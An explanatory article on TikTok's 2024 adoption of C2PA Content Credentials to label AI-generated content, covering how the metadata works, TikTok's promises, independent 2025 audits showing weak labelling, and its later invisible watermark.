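# TikTok's 2024 adoption of C2PA Content Credentials for labelling AI-generated content

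## Content Credentials and TikTok's AI labels before May 2024

Content Credentials are signed metadata, attached to an image, video or audio file, that record how people and software made and edited it. Some cameras, photo editors and AI image generators write them, and websites and apps can read them. On 9 May 2024 the short-video platform TikTok said it would use them to recognise AI-generated content (which it abbreviates to AIGC) from other companies' tools and label it for viewers. It also promised to attach them to content made on TikTok. There are therefore three separate things to check: whether TikTok reads the metadata on upload, whether viewers then see a label, and whether the file still carries any record of its origin after someone downloads it.

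### Who is behind the standard

Two organisations with confusingly similar names promote and write the standard. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the older one, the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), in November 2019, and Adobe still runs it with its own staff. The CAI recruits members, lobbies, runs teaching programmes and gives away software for reading and writing Content Credentials. By its own count, it had more than 5,000 members, including individuals, in September 2026. It also gives programmers practical guidance. For example, *Writing assertions and actions*, a page of its developer documentation, shows them how to label a file as the product of an AI tool.

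The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard itself. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded it in February 2021 to merge the CAI's technical work with Project Origin, a similar effort by Microsoft and the BBC aimed at news. The first version of the standard came out that December. C2PA operates under the Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared technology projects. It says it includes over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals and has a steering committee of 11 (C2PA, 2025).

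Adobe is central to both the CAI, which promotes Content Credentials, and the C2PA, which writes the standard, and its engineers maintain most of the free software. The two groups are therefore less separate in practice than their roles suggest, but the distinction still matters when reading company announcements. A company that joins the CAI has declared support for an idea, while one that implements the C2PA standard has had to build something. Even then, the standard is opt-in and sets out only how to write and check the metadata, so each platform decides what its users see.

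### Inside a manifest

C2PA calls the signed package in a file a manifest, but prefers "Content Credential" as the everyday name. A manifest contains a set of statements called assertions, a claim that gathers them together, and a signature on the claim.

An AI image generator writes assertions about an image before delivering it to the user. According to C2PA, there are 20 standard kinds of assertion, and toolmakers can add their own, but only two are compulsory. One lists the actions performed on the file, and the other ties the manifest to that particular file.

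The list of actions has to begin with how the file came into existence. Either the software created something new, or it opened something that already existed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives a worked example with an invented product, "Fabrikam Text2Image" version 3.5. The manifest has a "created" action, the date and time, the name and version of the software, and a field with the name digitalSourceType. In that field stands the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which means that a trained model made the whole thing without using existing media as its main input. This one field is the main machine-readable sign that a file is AI-generated. (The 2026 document describes a later version of the standard than the one TikTok started from, but the field is older than that.)

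C2PA adopted the vocabulary from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC also recommends that AI tools write the same value into a file's ordinary metadata, outside any manifest. Platforms can read it there too, but this metadata is unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can add or delete the value without leaving a trace.

Two further values cover mixtures. One, compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia, is for a file that someone has augmented, corrected or enhanced with generative AI, such as a photograph with an AI-made background. The other, compositeSynthetic, is for a composite with at least one AI-generated element. Neither value records how much of the picture the AI changed, so a platform that wants to label only "significant" AI editing can't rely on these values alone to identify it.

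Later edits make the AI marker harder to find. Suppose someone opens the Fabrikam picture in an editing program that supports the standard and retouches it by hand. The program writes a new manifest, which starts with an "opened" action, links to the original picture as its parent (an "ingredient", in C2PA's terms), and marks the retouching with the value humanEdits. The AI marker is now in the parent's manifest. Software that checks only the newest action would find only the human edit, so it has to follow the links to earlier manifests to detect the AI origin.

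The generator then ties the statements to the file. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length (256 bits for SHA2-256, one of the functions C2PA uses). Changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the same number. The generator writes this number into the second compulsory assertion, the "hard binding".

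It then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. The signature covers the claim, the claim covers the assertions, and one of the assertions covers the image, so a single signature protects them all. A program that checks the file recalculates the hashes, compares them with the stored ones, and tests the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the picture or replaced trainedAlgorithmicMedia with another value, one of these checks fails.

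The hash covers the file's data, so saving a video again at a lower quality breaks the match even if the video looks exactly the same. This is one of several reasons why manifests often don't survive being uploaded to a social media platform.

C2PA uses X.509 certificates to identify who made a signature. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that a website is genuine. A certificate authority checks an organisation and issues a certificate linking it to its key, and the program verifying the signature checks whether that authority is on a list of trusted ones. C2PA made such a list part of the standard only in January 2024, four months before TikTok's announcement, and at first kept it internally and unofficially. A public programme for admitting authorities and certifying products followed in 2025. Certificates also expire, so careful toolmakers add a time stamp from a trusted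 outside service to show that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

The signer is normally the maker of the software or device. A manifest from an image generator identifies the company behind the generator and usually contains nothing about the person who typed the prompt. C2PA leaves personal identity to optional extensions, partly to protect privacy.

### What a valid manifest proves

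If every check succeeds, a reader knows who signed the statements and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. C2PA states in its explainer that the system does not assess whether the recorded history is true. A photographer can stage a scene and get a valid manifest for it. In August 2025, within days of Nikon's announcement that one of its cameras would sign photographs, someone found a way to combine an outside image with a real photograph and have the camera sign the result. The signed statements were false even though the mathematics had worked as designed. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

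The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard, the history will not include the crop. If the picture then goes through a program that does support the standard, the new signer in effect vouches for the unrecorded crop too.

A signed AI marker is good evidence that a file is AI-generated, since the toolmaker itself declares that its model made the file and has few obvious reasons to declare this falsely. The absence of a marker is very weak evidence that a file is real. The file may come from a camera without the feature, from an AI tool whose maker never adopted the standard, or from a tool that did adopt it but whose metadata was lost along the way. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and warns against assuming anything about a file from their absence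 alone. A platform that reads manifests can therefore label some files as AI-generated with some confidence, but it can't use manifests to show that the rest are real.

### TikTok's labels in 2023 and early 2024

Before TikTok adopted Content Credentials, its own rules already required creators to label some AI-generated content. On 21 March 2023, the company announced rewritten Community Guidelines, which took effect on 21 April. *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*, by TikTok's head of product policy (de Bailliencourt, 2023), lists among the main changes stricter treatment of "synthetic media", meaning content created or modified with AI. Under TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023), creators had to clearly disclose synthetic or manipulated media that showed realistic scenes, including fake people, places or events that looked real. They could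 do this with a sticker or caption, using a word such as "fake" or "altered".

TikTok banned synthetic media that showed the likeness of a real private person or of anyone under 18, even if it was labelled. It gave public figures less protection, allowing a video of a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance, for example, but not a fake political or commercial endorsement. These rules were fairly specific for 2023. EU DisinfoLab (2023), a Brussels organisation that studies disinformation, compared platforms' policies late that year and found that only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence directly in their rules against disinformation.

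Disclosures in captions and stickers vary in wording and are easy to miss. In September 2023 TikTok gave creators a dedicated switch for labelling AI-generated content. *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) explains that creators could turn on the label for anything AI had completely generated or significantly edited, though they were required to disclose only realistic content. Social Media Today reported that viewers then saw the words "Creator labeled as AI-generated", and that creators who failed to flag such content risked its removal. TikTok had consulted David Rand of MIT on the wording, and he had found that people in many countries understood "AI generated" to mean generated by AI.

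One of the harder parts was deciding which content needed to be disclosed with the switch. Skin-smoothing filters and fabricated presidential speeches both use AI, for example. Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* mentions this difficulty in its summary of a case study that TikTok wrote for the non-profit, whose code of practice on synthetic media TikTok had backed at its launch in February 2023.

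TikTok also began to apply some labels itself. Content made with its own AI effects, the filters and generators inside the app, is simple to label because TikTok knows which effect the creator used and doesn't need to detect anything. In the same September announcement, it renamed these effects so that each had "AI" in its name and in the label on the video. By May 2024 it was labelling content made with them, as it told the Associated Press in a report carried by Fortune (2024). For other content, which is harder to label, TikTok said it would start testing an "AI-generated" label that it eventually planned to apply automatically to anything it detected as made or edited with AI. It did not explain how the detection would work.

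On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, twenty companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists TikTok among them, with Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) comes close to describing what TikTok would announce three months later. It gives C2PA's standard as an example of signed metadata, and its passage on detection mentions "ingesting open standards-based identifiers created by AI-producing companies", which means reading the marks that AI toolmakers put in their files.

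The accord obliged TikTok to do little, though. It was voluntary, its specific steps ran only through 2024, and it covered only deceptive content about elections. It listed reading toolmakers' marks as just one thing that detection "might include", alongside letting creators disclose their own use of AI, which TikTok already did. TikTok could therefore have complied fully without reading any manifests.

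TikTok labelled videos made with its own effects, and creators could label videos they had made with other companies' generators. If they didn't, TikTok had no dependable way of knowing that a video was AI-generated. It could use its experimental detection, fact-checkers or user reports, but these were all slow or uncertain. The people with the most to gain from passing off a fake as real were also the least likely to disclose it. Engadget's *TikTok will automatically label more AI-generated content in its app* likewise said that TikTok could find the disclosure rule difficult to enforce when creators used other companies' tools.

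Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024) quotes TikTok's case study as saying that if the companies building AI models did more to add provenance metadata or watermarks to their output, "it would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". The dating app Bumble, another of the eleven organisations that contributed cases, wanted the same thing and thought C2PA's standard could provide it if the whole industry supported it. Support was still patchy when the analysis came out in March 2024, but Adobe's image generator Firefly already attached Content Credentials, and OpenAI's DALL·E had started to do so that year. Images from those two tools could therefore carry the metadata, but platforms were not yet checking for it.

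## What TikTok announced in May 2024 and how the labelling works

TikTok began checking for Content Credentials metadata on 9 May 2024. It announced this on the American breakfast programme *Good Morning America* and published the details the same day. The plan had several parts, most of which were not ready yet.

### The promises and their timing

TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) said that, from the day of the announcement, TikTok would read Content Credentials on images and videos and label the AI-generated ones. According to ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*, the label would take some weeks to reach all users worldwide. Audio-only content would follow "soon". "Over the coming months", TikTok would also start attaching Content Credentials to TikTok content, and these would stay in the file after download.

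Press reports sometimes confused these parts. Goldman (2024), in *TikTok will automatically label AI-generated posts using Adobe’s Content Credentials*, listed audio among the things TikTok was beginning to label, but TikTok had postponed audio labelling. Goldman also wrote that content made with TikTok's own tools would now get its label through Content Credentials, but TikTok did not need metadata to label its own AI effects.

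Experts had warned TikTok that labels can confuse people who don't know what they mean, so it also promised 12 educational videos over the year with MediaWise, a media literacy programme of the Poynter Institute. It promised a separate campaign about AI labels and misleading AI content, with guidance from the human rights organisation WITNESS. TikTok reports on such work every six months under the EU's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Its report for the second half of 2024 puts the reach of the WITNESS campaign at 80 million users. According to the next report, the campaigns had run in Brazil, Germany, France, Mexico and the UK by mid-2025 and had reached more than 90 million. These figures count the people who saw the material but don't measure whether they understood the labels better afterwards.

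TikTok also joined both of the organisations behind Content Credentials. In a letter to US senator Mark Warner on 24 May, TikTok (2024) described itself as a General Member of the C2PA that supports its working groups. Warner had written on 14 May with questions about provenance, detection and elections. TikTok did not get a seat on the C2PA's steering committee until July 2026, when C2PA (2026) announced the upgrade.

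Warner first asked what TikTok was doing to attach Content Credentials to media made with its products. TikTok repeated the promises of 9 May almost word for word and gave no firmer date, but added that it was working with other members to "expand options for reading and writing metadata". Warner also asked how far TikTok's detection depended on the makers of generative AI. TikTok did not answer directly, but its detection depends completely on those makers for labels based on Content Credentials.

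TikTok said it acted because AI-generated content can mislead viewers who don't know it was made with AI. Adam Presser, its head of operations and trust and safety, told ABC News that users and creators were excited about AI, but that TikTok also wanted people to be able to tell fact from fiction. The letter to Warner opens with the elections of 2024, in which TikTok expected more than two billion people in over 50 countries to vote. The company may have had another reason to look responsible in Washington. Chapman (2024), in *TikTok commits to labeling AI-generated content to combat misinformation*, noted that two days before the labelling announcement, TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, had announced a lawsuit against a US law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. TikTok did not connect the lawsuit to its decision on labelling.

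### From an AI tool to a label

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded high street with OpenAI's DALL·E. OpenAI puts a signed manifest in the file, and IPTC confirms that OpenAI uses IPTC's vocabulary there to mark the content as AI-generated. The user saves the picture and posts it on TikTok. If the manifest is still in the file, TikTok's software finds the AI marker and adds an "AI-generated" label. At launch, the label appeared under the account's username, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). The user doesn't have to disclose anything and can't remove the label.

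According to ZDNET's *TikTok is the first social media app to implement Content Credentials*, TikTok labels content whose credentials identify it as AI-generated. A manifest alone should not trigger the label, because Leica had recently launched a camera that attaches Content Credentials to ordinary photographs, and an AI label on those would be false.

TikTok gave no further detail in the announcement or the letter to Warner about how it reads a manifest. It did not say, for example, whether it checks the signature or follows the links back to earlier manifests when somebody has retouched an AI picture by hand. Its treatment of files that mix AI with ordinary photography is also unclear. TikTok says it may apply the label to content that AI has completely generated or significantly edited. It can't tell from the markers alone which edits are significant, so it presumably has its own rule.

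Viewers get much less information than the manifest contains. TikTok puts the same label on videos made with its own AI effects, so viewers can't tell from it which tool made a picture, or when.

Automatic labelling works only if both the toolmaker and the platform use the standard, as The Business of Fashion pointed out at the time. Goldman listed four toolmakers that did so in May 2024: Adobe, OpenAI with DALL·E, Microsoft with its image tools, and the voice-cloning company Respeecher. Most of these tools produced still images, while TikTok is mainly a video app. OpenAI had promised to add credentials to its video generator, Sora, but had not yet released it to the public. TikTok could not label Respeecher's audio files until it could read credentials on audio. TikTok warned that the increase in auto-labels "may be gradual at first", because it can recognise only files that already carry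 the metadata.

The figures in its EU reports, including the one TikTok filed for the second half of 2025, fit this warning. They cover videos posted in EU countries:

| Period | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" | "AI-generated" (applied by TikTok) |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 6,362,451 | 2,970,847 |
| January–June 2025 | 8,693,946 | 5,414,577 |
| July–December 2025 | 10,145,261 | 22,326,352 |

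The number of labels TikTok itself applied grew by about 82% in the first half of 2025 and then roughly quadrupled, overtaking the number creators applied. TikTok counts videos made with its own AI effects together with uploads that carried credentials and doesn't give the split, so it's unclear how much of the growth is due to Content Credentials. More use of AI tools inside the app could have produced the same growth.

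### From TikTok to other platforms

TikTok also attaches Content Credentials to videos made on its platform. When someone makes a video with a TikTok AI effect, TikTok writes a manifest recording this, signs it to vouch for the file's history, and embeds it in the file. Anyone who downloads the video can open it in Verify, a public website for inspecting Content Credentials, to find out "when, where and how the content was made or edited", as TikTok put it. If someone posts the video on another platform that reads Content Credentials, that platform can label it without having to detect the use of AI itself.

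TikTok did not make clear which content this promise covered. It spoke of attaching credentials to "TikTok content", but then referred to AI-generated content "made on TikTok". Presser likewise told Goldman that content created on TikTok and then downloaded would have credentials. The picture of the flooded high street came from DALL·E, so a copy downloaded from TikTok will have Content Credentials only if TikTok has kept OpenAI's manifest or written a new one, and TikTok did not clearly promise to do either.

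It is also hard to establish when TikTok began attaching Content Credentials. Its page *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* is undated, but TikTok listed it among its new measures in its EU report for the second half of 2024. On that page, TikTok was still "working to attach" credentials. The report's list of AI measures includes reading them but not attaching them.

The earliest dated evidence of TikTok attaching Content Credentials appears to come from May 2025, a year after it promised to do so. That month it launched AI Alive, a tool that turns a photo into a video. PetaPixel's *TikTok’s New ‘AI Alive’ Tool Transforms Your Photos Into Videos* (2025) reported that every AI Alive video would contain C2PA metadata, so that people could trace its AI origin even after downloading it and sharing it elsewhere. TikTok does not seem to have announced when, or whether, it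 extended the practice to everything else made in the app, and it may have started earlier without saying so. Its list of AI measures for the first half of 2025 doesn't mention attaching credentials either, even though AI Alive came out in that period, so an omission from these lists is only weak evidence that TikTok wasn't attaching them.

There seems to be no date for audio labelling. In its EU reports up to the end of 2025, TikTok wrote that it may automatically label uploaded "content" that has Content Credentials. It did not specify a format, so this may or may not cover audio-only files.

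### Was TikTok first?

TikTok called itself the first video sharing platform to implement Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *A step closer to social media consumers* made the broader claim that TikTok was the first major social media platform to support the C2PA standard. Adobe's statement, reproduced in B&T's *TikTok Joins Adobe-founded Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) To Help Combat Misinformation*, is broader still because it omits the word "major".

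Meta was TikTok's closest rival in labelling AI-generated content. In February 2024, three months before TikTok's announcement, Meta said it was working with industry partners on technical standards for identifying AI-generated images, and that Facebook and Instagram users would see labels on them. Meta and YouTube had both said they planned to use Content Credentials, according to The Business of Fashion. But when TikTok switched on its system, Meta's labels were still some months away, and YouTube had only introduced a tool for creators to label their own AI videos, which doesn't require metadata. By September 2024 Meta had joined the C2PA's steering committee (Linux Foundation, *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*), giving it a more senior position there than TikTok. That same month, Adobe (2024) reported that Google was still exploring how to show Content Credentials to YouTube viewers,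 and only for content captured with a camera.

LinkedIn launched its version after TikTok, which Social Media Today's report on the launch named as an existing adopter. LinkedIn puts a small C2PA tag in the corner of an image, and users can tap it to read more about where the image came from. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* included much the same caveat as TikTok's, that not all AI-generated content could yet be identified.

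Twitter helped found the CAI in November 2019, but it had no C2PA standard to implement then because the C2PA did not exist until 2021. The CAI would have had good reason to know if Twitter had implemented the standard before TikTok, and it named TikTok as the first.

Both claims therefore seem right, as long as "implement" and "support" mean reading the metadata. TikTok was the first to launch, but probably not the first to announce a plan. Goldman went further and wrote that no other social media company had agreed to such labelling before TikTok, but that claim is doubtful given what Meta had already said.

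### What Adobe, the CAI and WITNESS made of it

The CAI called TikTok's move a "watershed integration". It said that camera makers, news publishers and brands were already adopting Content Credentials, but that ordinary people had little access to them, and that TikTok had over a billion users. It also said that wide availability would take time. Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel and chief trust officer, called the announcement a critical step. Both organisations promote the standard, so their enthusiasm is not surprising.

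In the interview with Goldman, Rao said that Content Credentials are meant to let people prove their work is authentic, not to catch all AI-generated content. TikTok was using them for nearly the opposite purpose, since its announcement offered a label for AI-generated videos but nothing for a photographer who wanted to show that a picture was real. The people most likely to get a label were therefore those who used AI tools whose makers attached Content Credentials and who left the metadata intact.

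Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, made a similar point to ABC News. Gregory thought such measures were worth having as "harm reduction", and that most people would be happy to use them if they didn't compromise privacy or creativity. But they were not a "silver bullet", and people who set out to deceive would find ways around them.

Goldman also raised security with Rao, citing research that found watermarks easy to remove from Content Credentials. Rao replied that the standard has three layers of protection: secure metadata, watermarks, and digital fingerprints, which identify a file by its content. TikTok mentioned only the metadata in its announcement.

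## How the metadata gets lost, and what tests found in 2025

A label can fail to appear for several reasons, some of them outside TikTok's control. One reason is that people often lose a file's metadata by accident.

### Where a file can lose its credentials

Some AI tools never write a manifest, and even a company that uses the standard may not apply it everywhere. In October 2025 OpenAI attached Content Credentials to videos from its new Sora app, but the developer version of Sora added neither these nor the visible Sora logo, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Sora videos could therefore reach TikTok with or without a manifest. Some other tools mark their files differently. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists an image from Meta's AI tool that had the value trainedAlgorithmicMedia in its ordinary metadata but no manifest, so a platform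 that checked only for manifests would have missed it.

Even if the tool writes a manifest, the user can lose it before posting. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the original's manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* also mentions uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format as possible causes of loss. Sometimes the manifest stays in the file but its hash no longer matches the content, and TikTok has not said whether it still applies a label in that case.

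Labels are also lost when people repost videos from one platform to another. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025), a study for the non-profit AI Forensics, describes an AI-generated clip of what looks like a nuclear explosion. Its creator had disclosed on YouTube that it was made with AI, but someone then posted it on TikTok without a label, as real footage from Iran.

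Even if the manifest reaches the platform intact, the platform may not look for it, or may find it and show viewers nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, that many platforms read the data but that "it is sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". He expected more of them to display it in the coming months. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) likewise reported that YouTube, TikTok and others had ways of detecting AI video but didn't always flag it to viewers right away. An outsider who sees no label usually can't tell whether the platform failed to read the manifest or read it and didn't display the result.

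Finally, the platform can remove the manifest from the copy it publishes. Video platforms normally convert each upload into several versions for different screens and connection speeds. These new files have a manifest only if the platform copies the original manifest or writes a new one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that some social media sites remove metadata during upload, and suggests that platforms preserve manifests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that most upload paths strip credentials.

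Removal at this stage doesn't have to affect the label, since the platform can read the manifest before it converts the file. But viewers then can't check the published copy in the Verify tool, and if they download it and post it elsewhere, the next platform has nothing to read. (Invisible watermarks, which are part of the picture or sound itself, are one attempt to get around this.)

### Two tests with new uploads

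In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora and checked that it had Content Credentials, which included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". Its reporters then posted the video on eight platforms, including TikTok, using the default settings for a new post. Because they had confirmed that the credentials were there, a missing label could not be the result of Sora failing to attach them.

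Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its label read "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI, and appeared in the description, which viewers see only if they click. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, and none gave users another way to see them. TikTok showed no warning and did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Google said that adoption would take time and the work was continuing.

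The result reflects worse on TikTok than on most of the other platforms, because TikTok had promised more. Among the platforms whose promises the newspaper described, only TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the standard to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had said they would use it to label AI images but had not mentioned video, and Snapchat seemed to have no connection with Content Credentials. A Sora clip with its manifest intact was the kind of file TikTok meant to label when it made its promise in May 2024, but TikTok did not label the clip when it was tested 17 months later.

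TikTok had not made clear whether it keeps another company's manifest in the file. In this test, it removed the manifest from the clip and doesn't seem to have written a replacement. It is still unknown whether TikTok's software read the manifest before removing it.

One clip is a very small sample, and TikTok may have handled files from older tools better than those from Sora, which was only weeks old. OpenAI also put a visible logo on Sora clips, which may have given viewers another clue, but customers on its "pro" plan could download some videos without it.

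Indicator also published a much larger test in October 2025. Over three weeks, it made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. Pinterest did best but labelled only 55% of AI images. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, although they are better placed than anyone to recognise it.

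In Indicator's audit, TikTok labelled the content made with its own in-app tool but no other AI video, so Content Credentials did not lead to a visible label on any other company's video. Some of those videos may have had no manifest for TikTok to read, so the audit alone doesn't prove that TikTok was at fault. But the Sora clip in the other test did have a manifest, and TikTok didn't label it either. Together, the two tests suggest that TikTok was responsible for at least part of the problem.

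The 33% figure depends on which tools Indicator chose and how it divided its posts among the five platforms, so it is not an estimate of how much AI content platforms label in ordinary use. The finding about TikTok is less sensitive to these choices because the result was the same for every outside video in the sample.

TikTok, Meta and Pinterest declined to comment on the record but gave Indicator some background information. They did not dispute the findings, and said that AI labelling was a work in progress that would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not reply. Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who co-founded a company that sells deepfake detection, thought the results showed that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Claire Leibowicz of Partnership on AI was more open to the possibility that the companies faced real technical obstacles, but wanted them to say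 what these were so that others could help. The range of files TikTok has to handle is a fairly obvious possible obstacle, but TikTok did not publicly offer this or any other explanation. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026.

### AI content already on TikTok

AI Forensics looked at AI content that other people had posted and counted how much of it had a label. It uploaded nothing itself.

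In the first of their two TikTok studies in 2025, Stanusch and colleagues used accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search TikTok on 16 and 26 June. They searched for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health, #history and some translations, and took the top 30 results for each search. Two people independently judged whether each video contained AI imagery, without seeing its hashtags or labels, and then discussed any disagreements.

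Roughly a quarter of the results contained AI imagery. Of those, 58% had no label or other disclosure in the first round and 41% in the second, ten days later. The drop probably reflects the small samples more than any change at TikTok, since each round included fewer than 200 AI videos, counting duplicates. The data support only a rough estimate that about half of the AI videos were undisclosed. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI imagery with other footage had a label, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI.

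Creators added nearly all of these labels. Only one video in the study had the "AI-generated" label, which TikTok applies itself. The researchers contrast this with TikTok's risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, in which TikTok emphasised that it had labelled over 4 million AI-generated videos within a year.

The second study looked at accounts that use AI tools to produce posts in bulk with little human involvement. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, monitored 354 of them from 13 August to 13 September 2025. They found many of them by setting up a new TikTok account, watching AI videos to the end and skipping everything else, so that TikTok recommended more AI videos. Together the 354 accounts had over 43,000 posts and 4.5 billion views. The breakdown of labels covers 25,150 posts:

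| Status of the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No label or disclosure | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| Creator switched on TikTok's AI label | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator disclosed AI in the description | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| TikTok applied its own label | 347 | 1.4% |
| TikTok apparently marked the post as not AI | 293 | 1.2% |

Creators had thus disclosed AI use in about 42% of the posts, and TikTok in just over 1%. Only 10% of creators labelled all their AI content, and about 30% never labelled any. Of those who disclosed AI use in the description, 85% did so within the first 80 characters, which viewers can see without expanding the text.

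The last row of the table is the least certain. It rests on an internal value in TikTok's data, which the researchers take to mean that TikTok's system wrongly judged a post not to be AI-generated. From this they estimate that TikTok's detection is 95% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts, where TikTok labelled only slightly more posts as AI than it apparently marked as not AI.

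In this sample, creators had switched on the label about 22 times as often as TikTok had applied one, whereas in TikTok's EU reports for the second half of 2025, its own labels far outnumbered those from creators. The two sets of figures cover different countries and overlap by only a couple of months. Still, one would expect this difference if most of TikTok's labels go to videos made with its own AI effects, since accounts that produce AI videos in bulk are more likely to use outside generators.

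However, neither study checked whether the uploaded files had Content Credentials. Many may have come from tools that don't attach them, or may have lost them before upload. The studies therefore show how often viewers got a label, but not how often TikTok ignored a manifest. Some of the unlabelled posts may also have complied with TikTok's rules, which require creators to disclose only realistic AI content, though over 80% of the AI videos in the June study were photorealistic. The August study deliberately sampled bulk producers, and the researchers counted every post from an AI-only account as AI-generated instead of judging each one. TikTok also seems to have been testing a new label wording at the time, "Contains AI-generated media", which makes it slightly less certain who applied which label.

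### Whether partial labelling makes other fakes more believable

Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that AI labels effectively informed people that content was fake, according to The Washington Post. The effect of partial labelling on how people judge unlabelled videos is less clear. Viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real.

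Psychologists have found something similar with warnings on disputed news, and call it the implied truth effect. When only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. But an AI label differs from these warnings because it indicates only how a picture was made, not whether a claim is disputed.

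In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested AI labels by showing 1,354 people in the EU and the US a series of news posts with images and asking them to judge whether the claims were true. Both true and false claims appeared with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with mistakes, where some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

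Participants who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims that came with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims that came with human-made images and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Overall, they were slightly worse than the group without labels at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing. The group whose labels contained mistakes caught fewer false claims with AI images than the group with correct labels.

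On TikTok, an unlabelled AI-generated fake looks just like an ordinary unlabelled video, so it should benefit from the same misplaced trust. This is an inference, because the experiment's planned comparisons were between whole groups and did not compare an unlabelled AI fake in a partly labelled feed with the same fake in a feed with no labels. The experiment also used still images in a survey, where people were thinking about whether each claim was true, which they may not do when scrolling through TikTok. Even so, the effects were small, with participants correctly rejecting false claims with AI images about 85% of the time when the image had a label and 82% when it didn't.

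## Invisible watermarks, new commitments and the tests of 2026

On 19 November 2025, a month after the tests by The Washington Post and Indicator, TikTok acknowledged that its labels may disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) describes this as a common problem in the industry, which TikTok sought to address with an invisible watermark.

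### A watermark that only TikTok can read

An invisible watermark alters pixels too slightly for viewers to notice, but detection software can find it even when the manifest is gone. In *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, a July 2026 conference talk about TikTok's system, Wu said such watermarks survive cropping, compression, resolution changes and sharing on social media far better than metadata does. According to Wu, TikTok can also use the watermark to retrieve a lost manifest, presumably because the watermark contains a reference to a copy that TikTok has kept.

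TikTok said it would add the watermark to content made with its own AI tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials. If someone makes a video with AI Editor Pro, downloads it, trims it in a program that drops the manifest, and posts it on TikTok again, TikTok can now find its own watermark and restore the label. It should also be able to recognise a DALL·E picture on a second upload, if the manifest was intact on the first.

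Wu reported that by July 2026 TikTok was watermarking millions of items a day and recognising content from its own tools when users re-uploaded it. Wu gave no figure for content from other companies' tools.

The watermark doesn't help with a file that reaches TikTok unmarked. A screenshot of the DALL·E picture, or a video whose generator wrote no manifest, carries no signal that would prompt TikTok to add a watermark.

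TikTok describes the watermark as one "that only we can read", so it doesn't help other platforms either. TikTok argues that this makes the watermark harder to remove, which is reasonable, since someone with a detector could keep altering a file until the detector stopped finding the watermark. But if someone strips the manifest from a TikTok AI video and posts it on Instagram, Instagram can't use the watermark to label it. TikTok therefore said it would keep reading Content Credentials and adding them to AI content made in the app.

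In the same announcement, TikTok said it was testing a setting that lets people choose how much AI-generated content appears in their feeds. TikTok did not explain how the setting identifies such content. If it relies on the labels, people who asked for less AI content may still see AI videos that were not labelled. Over the previous year, TikTok had also updated the labels to show whether they came from the creator, TikTok's detection or the use of a TikTok AI tool.

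### The steering committee seat

On 10 July 2026 TikTok announced that it was joining the C2PA's steering committee. It had been a General Member of the C2PA since May 2024, so headlines such as The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) were wrong, although the article itself mentions the committee. According to C2PA (2026), TikTok will now help guide the standard's technical development.

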